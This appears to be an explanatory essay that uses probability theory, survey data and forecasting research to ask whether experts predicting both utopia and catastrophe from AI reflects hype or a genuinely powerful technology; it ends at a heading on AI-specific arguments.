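# When experts predict both utopia and catastrophe: evidence of hype or of a powerful technology?

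## What is in dispute, and the terms needed to judge it

A paired claim about a technology is a statement or forecast that gives real weight to both an extremely good outcome and an extremely bad one. People make many such claims about artificial intelligence (AI), and some of the clearest come from the researchers who work on it. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They asked what it would mean for humanity in the long run if machines could one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Of these researchers, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. So about a third of everyone asked was hopeful on balance and still saw at least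 a 5% chance of something like extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

Some critics see paired claims like these as a sign of poor judgement or of hype. Hype here means claims about a technology's power that go beyond the evidence, whether or not the speaker believes them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal" technology like electricity, object that both utopian and dystopian visions tend to treat it as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

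The rival reading is that a sensible observer would make a paired claim in advance about a technology that really is powerful. The journalist Matthew Yglesias wrote in *What the AI debate is really about* (2024) that "powerful technologies with massive upside often also have significant downside." He pointed out that an unregulated electricity market would cause unacceptable pollution and death, and that nobody calls the people who want utilities regulated "electricity doomers".

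On both readings, the experts believe that AI is powerful. The dispute is over whether their belief is any evidence that it is.

"Power" here means the size of the change a technology can cause, whether good or bad. It differs from breadth. Economists call a technology general-purpose when most of the economy uses it, it keeps improving, and it leads to further inventions. Electricity is the usual example. A hydrogen bomb is very powerful but not at all general-purpose. Comparing AI to electricity could therefore mean that AI will affect many things, or that it will change them a great deal.

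A forecaster who divides 100% among possible outcomes has made a probability distribution. Its tails are the extreme ends, here the very good and very bad outcomes. Its spread is how widely the probability is distributed over the outcomes. Statisticians often measure spread by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical outcome falls from the average. Two people can expect the same thing on average but differ greatly in spread if one is sure that AI will leave life about as good as it is now and the other thinks AI is equally likely to bring utopia or catastrophe.

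### Three forms of paired claim

"Experts predict both utopia and catastrophe" can describe at least three different situations, and people on both sides of the argument slide between them.

In the simplest case, one person gives weight to both extremes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) quotes him as saying that otherwise "it'll go not just fine, it'll go really, really great." These predictions are compatible, just as a surgeon can expect a risky operation either to cure a patient or to kill him. Amodei's version is unusual because it leaves so little room for outcomes in between. The researchers in the survey could also put probability on outcomes that were mildly good, neutral or mildly bad, and 64% of them put at least some on both extremes.

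A group of experts can be divided even when no member is torn between extremes. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who considers it effectively zero. At least one of them is badly wrong, and averaging their estimates to "about 50%" would describe a view that neither holds.

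Economists ran into this problem long ago with forecasts of inflation. Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987), in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, distinguished consensus, which is how closely different people's predictions agree, from uncertainty, which is how diffuse each person's own probabilities are. Using American survey data that included both single best guesses and probabilities, they found that the scatter between the best guesses tended to understate how unsure the forecasters were. Forecasters can agree closely even when each has considerable doubt. By the law of total variance, if everyone's forecasts are pooled with equal weight, the variance of the result (the square of its standard deviation) equals the average of the individuals' own variances plus their disagreement, measured as the variance of their average predictions.

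A made-up example shows why this matters for AI. Two panels of ten experts forecast whether the outcome will be extremely bad (scored −1), extremely good (+1) or in between (0). On the first panel, each expert gives a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, 10% to an extremely good one and 80% to something in between. On the second, one expert is certain the outcome will be extremely bad, one is certain it will be extremely good and eight are certain it will be in between. Both panels have the same pooled forecast, 10% extremely bad, 80% in between and 10% extremely good, with a variance of 0.2. All of that variance is personal uncertainty on the first panel and disagreement on the second, but a reader who sees only the pooled figures can't tell the two panels apart.

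It also matters what the experts disagree about. Axios remarked that both sides of the debate think AI is enormously powerful. That is a fair description of Amodei and of Marc Andreessen, the technology investor who expects a techno-utopia. Yglesias thinks it is untrue of most people outside the "doom" camp, whom he describes as doubtful about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and more positive about Silicon Valley. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar split in experts' published statements. Some experts expect AI to overturn the world order or end human life. A large and mixed remainder expects it to take over many human tasks while leaving states and economies recognisable. If that is right, much of the disagreement is about how powerful AI will be and rather little is about whether its effects will be good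 or bad, so the disagreement can hardly count as expert testimony that AI is powerful.

Some organisations publicly assert both extremes. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as Amadori and colleagues note, while their companies went on building and selling the technology. An organisation has no probability distribution, and its staff may disagree. Its hopeful and frightening statements may come from different departments, and its audiences include investors, regulators, recruits and customers. It is therefore a mistake to infer a range of expected outcomes from a company's public statements as if the company were one careful forecaster, though this is easy to do when a chief executive speaks for himself and the firm at the same time.

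### Three explanations, which can all be true

One possible reason people predict both utopia and catastrophe from AI is that they gain by exaggerating. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, and that nothing could be more powerful than a technology that might end the species. On this account, warnings of catastrophe are part of the sales pitch, an idea that some critics call "criti-hype".

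If financial interest were the main cause, people with a large stake in AI should describe it as more powerful than equally well-informed people without one. They should make stronger claims in public than in confidence, and stronger claims when their companies are raising capital. People who give up their stake should make milder claims. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, does not fit that last prediction well. He left with a stronger warning than most of his former colleagues give, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio answers that such talk helps to sell AI "intentional or not". Richard Seymour (2026), in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, likewise accepts that Coxon believes what he says. That may be so, but a sales effect that does not depend on motives can explain why an industry might tolerate or spread such claims. It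 is much less useful for explaining why a particular person made them or for judging whether they are right.

A second possibility is that the speakers are sincere but their probabilities are wrong. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten unrelated events a 10% chance. If she is well calibrated, about one of them should happen. Her 10% is too low if, over many such lists, three or four events in every ten happen, and too high if almost none do. One list is weak evidence, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see none of her ten events happen about 35% of the time, and two or more about 26% of the time.

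Sincere people can overstate the probability of extreme outcomes for ordinary reasons. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point to selection, because the belief that AI can change the world is a main motive for becoming an AI researcher, and the field then keeps reinforcing that belief. They also note that one common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so forecasters who are unsure do better to report the high end of their range. The same caution would raise estimates for very good outcomes as well as very bad ones.

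If sincere error were the main cause, people would say the same things in private as in public, and they would act on their beliefs by changing jobs or resigning. Specialists would assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters from outside the field. On questions that have since been resolved, dramatic events would have happened less often than the specialists predicted. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, holds roughly this view of Coxon. He rejects the forecast but values the warning for what it shows about the thinking of people inside OpenAI and Anthropic.

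The third possibility is that the technology is powerful and nobody yet knows whether its effects will be good or bad. If so, people with nothing to gain from promoting it should also make paired claims after studying it closely. A person should give both extremes more weight as she imagines more capable machines, because each gain in ability increases both the good and the harm AI could do. Small-scale benefits and harms should already be appearing. Past technologies that proved powerful should have drawn paired claims early on, while weak ones mostly should not have. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are skeptical of extinction forecasts, accept the central step in this reasoning. They write that it is "perfectly rational" for anyone who believes the technology is "terrifyingly powerful" to see a serious chance that its effects will be negative, but they think it is a mistake to believe the technology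 is that powerful.

These explanations are more compatible than the disagreement between their proponents suggests. Interest concerns why someone makes a claim, calibration concerns how good the numbers are, and power concerns what the machines can do. Serazio says that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, and Axios commented "Probably true!" on the view that AI is unimaginably powerful before calling the same view self-serving. Similarly, a company that sells fire extinguishers profits from warnings about fire, even though the danger is real. Still, evidence for one explanation can make the claims weaker support for another. If AI executives would talk of extinction and abundance regardless of what their products could do, then their talk is not evidence that AI is powerful, and anyone who thinks it is needs other evidence.

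### Why one event cannot show who was right

It would be convenient to wait and see. But calibration belongs to a set of forecasts, and the future of AI happens once. Suppose one forecaster gives catastrophe a 10% chance, another gives it 1%, and no catastrophe comes. The first had put 90% on that result and the second 99%, so events favour the second by a factor of only 1.1, which is next to nothing. A catastrophe would favour the first by ten to one, but if the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be there to keep score. The only result that anyone could live to record is the one that barely tells the two forecasters apart. (A golden age would at least leave witnesses, though it too would be a single case.)

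The usual remedy is to judge forecasters on their other predictions, but Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to doubt that it works here. Skill may not carry over from one subject to another. If someone with a fine record on elections predicted that aliens would land within the year, few people would start to expect them. Forecasts about the distant future also take a long time to check. And overestimating rare events barely changes a forecaster's overall score. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. To be 95% sure that the first scores better, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

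Those enormous totals depend on the two forecasters answering different questions and the judge looking only at their overall scores. A judge who checked only the cautious forecaster's 1% predictions would need far fewer forecasts to detect her error. In the thought experiment, those events happen half as often as she says, so about ten of two thousand would occur, rather than the twenty she predicted. The problem remains, because nobody has even twenty settled forecasts about the fate of civilisation, let alone two thousand.

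These numbers still have meaning. Scott Alexander argues in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) that a percentage is a clearer way of saying "unlikely" or "very unlikely", and is not meant to show how much its author knows. A fair coin has a 50% chance of heads, and so does a coin biased in an unknown direction, for anyone who has not seen it tossed. Similarly, a researcher's 5% estimate for extinction may come from years of work or from a casual guess, and readers cannot tell which from the figure alone.

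That leaves indirect evidence. Molly Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, written while she worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, suggests checking who keeps getting short-term questions about AI wrong. She argues that if the pace of progress constantly surprises someone, others have reason to doubt their claim that it is all hype. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that extinction is too unlike those short-term questions for skill at forecasting them to transfer, and they may well be right about extinction. But a paired claim covers both how powerful AI will become and where that power will lead, and short-term forecasting records are far more relevant to the first part than to the second.

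## What paired forecasts imply in probability theory

A forecaster can expect both utopia and catastrophe from one technology without contradicting herself, as long as she is certain of neither. If "extremely good" and "extremely bad" exclude each other, their probabilities can add up to at most 100%, and the remainder goes to the outcomes in between. She can therefore give 40% to each, but not 70% to one and 40% to the other. If she did, she should be willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the outcome is extremely good, and 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is extremely bad. The two tickets would cost her $1.10 and return at most $1.

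Even this limit doesn't apply when both outcomes can happen. AI might end most disease by 2045 and destroy civilisation by 2100, so a forecaster could coherently give each event a 70% chance. Coherence is therefore very easy to achieve. It is harder to say what a person must believe about a technology to make a paired claim, and what a listener should conclude from it.

### Why both tails need a wide spread

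Suppose outcomes are scored on a scale where 0 is a world about as good as today's, anything above +3 is extremely good, and anything below −3 is extremely bad. Suppose also that a forecaster's probabilities follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The mean, which is the outcome she expects on average, and the standard deviation then determine all of her probabilities.

| Mean | Standard deviation | Extremely good | Extremely bad |
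|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 20% | 12% |
| 3 | 1 | 50% | 0.0000001% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 2% |

Tripling the standard deviation while the mean stays at 0.5 makes the good tail about 30 times as likely and the bad tail about 500 times as likely. Raising the mean to 3 while the standard deviation stays at 1 instead increases the good tail to 50% and nearly eliminates the bad one. Shifting a curve of any shape towards the good end can only add to the good tail and take away from the bad one. So a more powerful technology raises both tails only if its power widens the spread, and someone who has merely come to expect better results from a technology should worry about it less.

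In *Increasing Risk*, Rothschild and Stiglitz gave economists their standard description of such a widening, the mean-preserving spread, which moves probability from the centre of a distribution to its tails without changing the mean. Its effect depends on what the forecaster already expects. If she already expects an extremely good outcome, as in the last two rows, extra uncertainty leaves the chance of that outcome at 50% and only adds a 2% chance of catastrophe.

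Power is perhaps easiest to picture as a multiplier. If every outcome in the top row becomes three times as large, the mean rises to 1.5 and the standard deviation to 3, and the tails become 31% and 7%. Both tails grow because some of the original outcomes were below zero. If none had been, multiplying them would have made great benefits more likely without producing a catastrophe. Inferring "both extremes are possible" from "powerful" therefore also requires the premise that the technology could do harm as well as good, which doesn't follow from probability theory.

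Whether or not her distribution is a bell curve, a forecaster who gives probability *g* to outcomes of at least +3 and *b* to outcomes of −3 or worse must have a standard deviation of at least 6√(*gb*/(*g*+*b*)). For a 10% chance of each extreme, this minimum is about 1.3. For a 50% chance of the good extreme and none of the bad, it is zero, so a purely utopian forecast requires no spread. The shape of the distribution still greatly affects how likely the extremes are. A forecaster who puts 90% on exactly zero and 5% on each extreme has a standard deviation of 0.95, slightly less than in the top row of the table, but she gives an extreme outcome about 15 times the probability it has in that row.

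### Spread from power and spread from ignorance

A wide spread may be evidence about the technology or only about the forecaster. An engineer who has studied a device for years might give 20% to an extremely good outcome and 12% to an extremely bad one because she knows that its effects will be large but depend on decisions nobody has made yet. A stranger with no idea what is inside a sealed box might give the same numbers, but only the engineer's are evidence about the device.

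Engineers make a related distinction between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the person building a model sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if she sees none. The classification therefore depends on the model. A coin toss normally counts as aleatory, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that anyone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance, which would make the uncertainty epistemic. Forecasts about AI mix the two kinds in unstated proportions, which is one way to understand the complaint, in the subtitle of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that speculation "gets laundered through pseudo-quantification".

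Most forecasters are somewhere between the engineer and the stranger, because they are unsure whether the technology is powerful. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that it is powerful, with the tails in the table's second row, and a 90% chance that it is weak, with the tails in the top row. Overall, she should give 2.6% to an extremely good outcome and 1.2% to an extremely bad one. Nearly all of that 1.2% comes from the case where the technology is powerful. She would only have to raise her probability that the technology is powerful to about 41% to reach a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, the threshold in the figures from Grace and colleagues' survey. So in this model, a person can give an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance and still think the technology is probably weak.

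Uncertainty about the multiplier has an especially strong effect on the tails. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, studied this for global warming, where the uncertain multiplier is roughly how much the planet warms for a given rise in greenhouse gases. If the economic outcome follows a bell curve with a known standard deviation, disasters far from the mean are extremely rare. If the forecaster has to estimate the standard deviation from a limited number of observations, they must average over many possible bell curves, some of them very wide, which produces a Student-t distribution with much fatter tails. With four degrees of freedom (roughly, only a handful of observations), the chance of landing more than three units below the mean is 2%, compared with 0.13% for the bell curve. At six units it is about 0.2%, compared with one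 in a billion.

Weitzman concluded that the vaguer the probability of a climate catastrophe, the more weight policy should give it. That may well be right as policy advice, but a fat tail is weak evidence of a technology's power, because people would have fat-tailed beliefs about any multiplier they had little experience of, whether it later turned out to be large or small.

Doubt about the model also limits how small a tail should be. The third row of the table has a bad tail of 0.0000001%, but no one should be that sure that the bell curve was the right model. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a correction. The probability of a catastrophe is its probability if the argument is sound, times the chance that the argument is sound, plus its probability if the argument is flawed, times the chance of a flaw. If the model behind the third row has a 1% chance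 of being badly wrong, and catastrophe would then have a 5% chance, the bad tail becomes 0.05%, half a million times as large as before. The correction also lowers estimates that are close to 100%.

Ord and colleagues' argument gives almost everyone a reason to assign some probability to both extreme outcomes of a new technology, so tiny paired probabilities mean very little. The argument doesn't justify large ones, because, as they observe, allowing for a rare error barely changes an estimate that is already around 10%. Someone whose estimate for catastrophe is as high as Amodei's needs a positive reason to think that AI is powerful and dangerous.

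### What a listener should conclude

Suppose a listener with no expertise hears a paired claim and wants to know whether the technology really is very powerful. She needs three numbers: how probable she thought this beforehand, how often people make paired claims about powerful technologies, and how often they make them about weak ones. Dividing the second number by the third gives the likelihood ratio. She can then apply Bayes' theorem, which *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) describes roughly as the rule that evidence raises the probability of the hypotheses that made it likely, in proportion to how likely they made it.

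In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 new technologies are very powerful and the rest are weak. People make paired claims about 60 of the powerful ones (60%) and 135 of the weak ones (15%), so the likelihood ratio is 4. Of the 195 technologies with paired claims, 60 are powerful, so hearing such a claim raises a listener's estimate that a technology is powerful from 10% to 31%. The claim is evidence of power, though the technology is still more likely to be weak.

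Now suppose promoters discover that talk of danger sells, and start making paired claims about half of the weak technologies, or 450 of them. Only 60 of the 510 technologies with paired claims are then powerful, so the listener's estimate falls to 12%. The powerful technologies haven't changed, but the claims have lost most of their value as evidence because promoters now make them almost as often about weak technologies as about powerful ones, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2.

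This is the strongest conclusion that critics of hype can draw from probability theory, and they can draw it without showing that any promoter is lying. But it only removes a paired claim's value as evidence that a technology is powerful. The claim would be evidence that the technology is weak only if people made such claims more often about weak technologies than about powerful ones. In this example, they would have to make them about more than 60% of weak technologies.

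The ratio also depends on who is speaking. A listener might reasonably use 4 for a scientist with nothing to sell and 1.2 for a chief executive who is raising money, even if both say the same thing. Two independent speakers with a ratio of 4 would raise her probability from 10% to 64%, and three would raise it to 88%. If the others are only repeating the first, she should stay at the 31% she reached after the first. AI researchers read many of the same papers, and many of them entered the field because they believed AI matters, so a survey of thousands of them provides far fewer independent signals than it has respondents, though nobody knows how many fewer.

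Her starting point matters just as much. With a ratio of 4, someone who began at 1% ends at 4%, while someone who began at 50% ends at 80%. They can hear the same expert, reason equally well and remain far apart. Thomas gives a medical version of the mistake of ignoring the starting point, called base-rate neglect. A negative result on a good test is strong evidence that a patient is healthy, but a doctor who was almost sure of the disease beforehand may still be fairly sure of it afterwards. (The rates of 60%, 15% and 50% are assumptions, and only the record of past technologies could replace them with real ones.)

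A listener can't learn from the pairing which extreme is coming. Before she heard the claim, she gave the technology a 10% chance of being powerful, which implied a 2.6% chance of an extremely good outcome and a 1.2% chance of an extremely bad one. The claim raises the first figure to 31% and the other two to 6.7% and 3.8%. Both extremes become more likely because both depend on the technology being powerful. But if it is powerful, the odds of an extremely good outcome against an extremely bad one are about five to three, both before and after the claim. Those odds would change only if people made paired claims more readily about powerful technologies that later went well, or about those that later went badly. An expert who says "40% utopia, 5% catastrophe" does express a view about direction, but a listener who adopts it is trusting the expert to know how people will use the technology,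 which is a different skill from recognising that it is powerful.

### Pairs that nobody holds

Suppose half of a group of experts give an extremely good outcome a 40% chance and an extremely bad one 0%, while the other half give the reverse. The average is 20% for each, so a newspaper could report that experts see a one-in-five chance each of utopia and catastrophe, even though no expert in the group believes that.

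Statisticians call such an average a linear pool. With outcomes again scored −1, 0 and +1, this pool has a variance of 0.40. The experts' own uncertainty accounts for 0.24 of that, and disagreement between the two halves accounts for the other 0.16. Krüger (2024) shows in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* that a large family of other uncertainty measures can be split the same way.

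Averaging forecasts can mislead even when every expert is right about the odds. Suppose two coin tosses decide a technology's fate. Two heads bring an extremely good outcome, two tails an extremely bad one, and one of each something in between. One expert sees only the first coin and another sees only the second. An expert who sees heads correctly reports a 50% chance of the good extreme and no chance of the bad one, and an expert who sees tails correctly reports the reverse. The average of their forecasts is a paired forecast, with 25% on each extreme, only when they see different sides. But neither extreme can happen in that case, because one coin is heads and the other is tails.

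Krüger works through a similar example in which each forecaster sees one part of a sum, and proves a general result about combining forecasts. If every forecaster is realistic, meaning that their errors are on average as large as they expect, the combined forecast is underconfident. It spreads probability more widely than the results justify, but still scores better than the individual forecasts do on average. Both effects grow as the forecasters disagree more.

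Real experts may be less realistic in their forecasts. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, the calibration of a pooled forecast depends on how many forecasts go into it, how overconfident they are and how much they disagree about the likely outcome. If the forecasters are overconfident, the extra spread from averaging can be a useful correction. But people like Yampolskiy and LeCun hold rival theories, rather than each having seen half of the coins, so combining their evidence would not give a sensible answer in the middle.

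Separate averages for the good and the bad outcome can't establish that even one person gives weight to both extremes. A survey can avoid this problem by counting such people directly, as Grace and colleagues did.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

Once the results of many forecasts are in, a judge needs a way to compare the forecasters that doesn't tempt them to report probabilities they don't believe. A scoring rule gives each forecaster a penalty based on her probabilities and what happened. The rule is proper if she can't expect a lower penalty by reporting anything other than what she believes (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*).

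Some natural-looking rules fail this test. One such rule counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty is the gap between that number and the forecast. A forecaster who believes that a catastrophe has a 10% chance then expects a penalty of 0.18 if she says so and only 0.10 if she says 0%, so she can lower her expected penalty by denying the danger. The Brier score squares the gap. Her expected penalty is then 0.09 if she says 10%, 0.10 if she says 0% and 0.13 if she says 30%, so she does best by reporting what she believes. The logarithmic score, which takes the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened, is also proper.

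An honest forecaster who gives both extremes a real chance can still lose most rounds to a sceptic who rules them out. Suppose the true chances are 10% extremely bad, 80% in between and 10% extremely good. She forecasts exactly that, while the sceptic puts 100% on the middle. A judge scores each forecast by adding up the squared gaps between forecast and result for all three outcomes, so lower is better. When the middle happens, the sceptic scores 0 and she scores 0.06, so the sceptic wins four rounds in five on average. When an extreme happens, the sceptic scores 2 and she scores 1.46. Her long-run average is 0.34, against the sceptic's 0.40, but it takes many rounds to show that she is the better forecaster.

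A good score requires more than calibration. Waghmare and Ziegel describe how meteorologists split a forecaster's expected score into miscalibration, the difficulty of the questions, and discrimination, which is how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. A forecaster who gave every new technology a 10% chance of each extreme might be perfectly calibrated, if those were the long-run rates. But she would have said the same of AI whatever it was like, so her claim about AI would have a likelihood ratio of 1. To judge whether AI is unusually powerful, a listener needs to know which technologies the speaker did not make paired claims about.

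Scores are weakest at judging forecasts of extreme outcomes, which matter most in paired claims. Waghmare and Ziegel report that, for outcomes on a continuous scale, there is always a forecast with the wrong kind of tail whose expected score is as close as one likes to that of the true distribution. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, prove that using several scoring rules together doesn't solve the problem. They propose checking the extremes directly, by testing whether outcomes pass a high threshold as often as forecast, and whether those that pass it go as far beyond it as forecast. They tried the method on rainfall in Europe, where downpours are common enough to provide the data. A yes-or-no question such as "will there be a catastrophe?" avoids the mathematical difficulty, because the Brier score is still proper for it, but testing the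 forecasts still requires a record of enough catastrophes.

Judging forecasters only by whether they predicted past disasters can favor those who exaggerate. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows this with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes, comparing an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each of the ideal forecaster's predictions. Over all the outcomes, the ideal forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Over only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's average error was lower, at 1.16 compared with 1.35. If the public judges forecasters only after catastrophes, then always predicting catastrophe is a good strategy, and *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) notes that forecasters who expect to be judged this way have an incentive to exaggerate.

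Experts can also be punished for the reverse error, failing to warn of a disaster that then happens. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists of involuntary manslaughter, and they were not finally cleared until the country's Supreme Court ruled in 2015. People who predict both extremes can claim credit even more easily than the simulated extremist, because they can point to whichever one occurs. They lose that advantage if someone also counts the technologies for which neither occurred.

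### Clean records and missing witnesses

It is fair to count predicted catastrophes that never happened, but they are weaker evidence against a forecaster than they may seem. Suppose a forecaster gave each of ten technologies a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and none did. If the risks were independent, the chance of that outcome was 35% under her estimates and 90% under those of a sceptic who gave each technology a 1% chance. The record therefore favours the sceptic by about 2.6 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely to be right should now be about 72% confident in the sceptic, which is well short of refuting the forecaster.

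If the forecaster is right to give each technology a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of a clean record falls below 5% only after 29 technologies. If she had said 1% each time, it would take 299. Both totals assume the risks are independent. If all ten risks instead depended on one shared fact, such as whether governments can control dangerous inventions, then in the most extreme case either all ten catastrophes would happen or none would. The forecaster would then expect a clean record 90% of the time, so a clean record would be almost no evidence against her. Her warnings may also have led people to take precautions. This arithmetic can't establish how accurate real forecasters have been or how often real technologies have ended in disaster, which have to be checked against the historical record.

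Extinction leaves no witnesses, which also complicates what people can infer from having survived. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom argue that people can't simply infer safety from humanity's survival, since anyone who looks back will find that their own species survived. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that estimates based on the historical record systematically understate the frequency of catastrophes that would have left no observers.

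In their main example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Of the periods that life survives, only one in eleven, or about 9%, includes an eruption. Survivors would apparently underestimate the chance of an eruption by a factor of 5.5.

Thomas thinks this is a mistake. With eruptions that frequent and that deadly, life would last ten periods only about 0.25% of the time. If eruptions came in 9% of periods, it would last that long about 43% of the time. So being alive to look at the rocks is strong evidence that eruptions are rare, and this cancels the bias. Survivors who find eruptions in 9% of a long series of periods should believe that the true rate is close to 9%. Thomas imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history from a safe distance. She would have existed whatever happened here, so this bias doesn't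 apply to her. A person on Earth has essentially the same evidence, so if she should conclude that the risk is low, he should too.

Thomas's argument seems better, because what people should believe depends on their evidence, not on whether they could have survived to see a different outcome. He acknowledges that it rests on a disputed premise about how people should reason when their own existence depends on chance. The disagreement matters little for a short list of technologies. If the catastrophe is extinction, a record of ten technologies without one favours the sceptic by 2.6 to 1 on Thomas's view, and favours neither side on the view that survival is uninformative.

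## Whether a general-purpose technology must have both extremes

Probability theory leaves room for a technology that is very powerful and hardly dangerous at all. Anyone who infers from AI's power that it could end in catastrophe needs a further argument, which usually runs like this:

1. A powerful technology lets people do more of whatever they are trying to do.
2. It works as well for bad purposes as for good ones, and it makes mistakes more costly.
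3. The more capable it becomes, the larger its effects are, good and bad alike.
4. So a capable enough technology could bring about either an extremely good outcome or an extremely bad one.

Some powerful technologies don't work equally well for good and bad purposes. The smallpox vaccine saved many millions of lives but would make a poor weapon, and nerve gas is the reverse. A technology's benefits can also grow without its harms growing. A better fire alarm saves more lives without helping arsonists.

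Also, the conclusion is only that both outcomes could happen. Yglesias is careful to write that powerful technologies could doom humanity "if, and only if," people press on heedlessly.

### Many uses, and one very bad one

A defender of the argument can reply that AI, unlike a vaccine, has far too many uses for all of them to be harmless. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the standard account of general-purpose technologies in *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* (1995). Their criteria include wide use, continued improvement and "innovational complementarities", which means that progress in the technology makes invention more productive in the industries that use it. For example, better computer chips make it worthwhile to design new devices, and sales of those devices pay for better chips. This feedback can make a technology's effects very large,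 but harm is not one of the criteria.

A technology with thousands of uses will almost certainly have some harmful ones, which makes it dual-use. Officials first applied that term to goods with both civilian and military uses, and biologists now also apply it to research that could help people make either medicines or weapons. But the harms need not be catastrophic, since kitchen knives are also dual-use and don't threaten civilisation.

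Having many uses can even make a technology safer overall. Suppose each use is equally likely to do two units of good or one unit of harm. A technology with only one use then has a 50% chance of doing harm. With 10,000 unrelated uses, the expected total is 5,000 units of good and the standard deviation is only 150, so net harm is practically impossible.

That reassurance fails if one use can do more harm than all the others do good, or if the uses go wrong together, as they might if thousands of businesses relied on the same AI model with a hidden flaw. A catastrophe also doesn't require a general-purpose technology, since an engineered virus with a single use could cause one.

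### What makes a technology catastrophic

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the worst single use of a technology. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't uninvent a technology.

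In his main thought experiment, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Real bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Even if the imaginary bomb were only as powerful as a real one, it would be far more dangerous because so many more people could build it.

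For illustration, suppose one person in a million would destroy a city in a given year if he had the means. If nine people have the means, the chance that any of them does it that year is about 1 in 110,000. If ten million people have them, they will destroy about ten cities a year.

How much damage one attack can do also matters. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people who could build a small nuclear device after a year's work. That would make terrorism much worse, but most cities might survive. If the same team could just as easily make a disease that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

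A catastrophe can happen even if nobody wants to cause one. Bostrom also describes weapons that give an advantage to whichever government strikes first, and pollution that is harmless when one person causes it but ruinous when everyone does. In these cases, ordinary motives such as fear and profit are enough. An experiment could also cause a catastrophe by accident, through a hidden risk.

Whether people can notice and correct an error in time depends partly on how fast it spreads. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly treats scale as a risk of its own. A prejudiced manager rejects job applicants one at a time, while an automated system can reject far more of them, far faster.

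Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world greatly improves its policing and global governance. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

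The hypothesis gives only limited support to claims that pair utopia with catastrophe. It concerns the whole urn, so it could be true even if no technology were both useful and dangerous. It also makes catastrophe depend on institutions as well as inventions, so nobody can judge the risk of catastrophe from the technology alone.

### Arguments made for AI in particular

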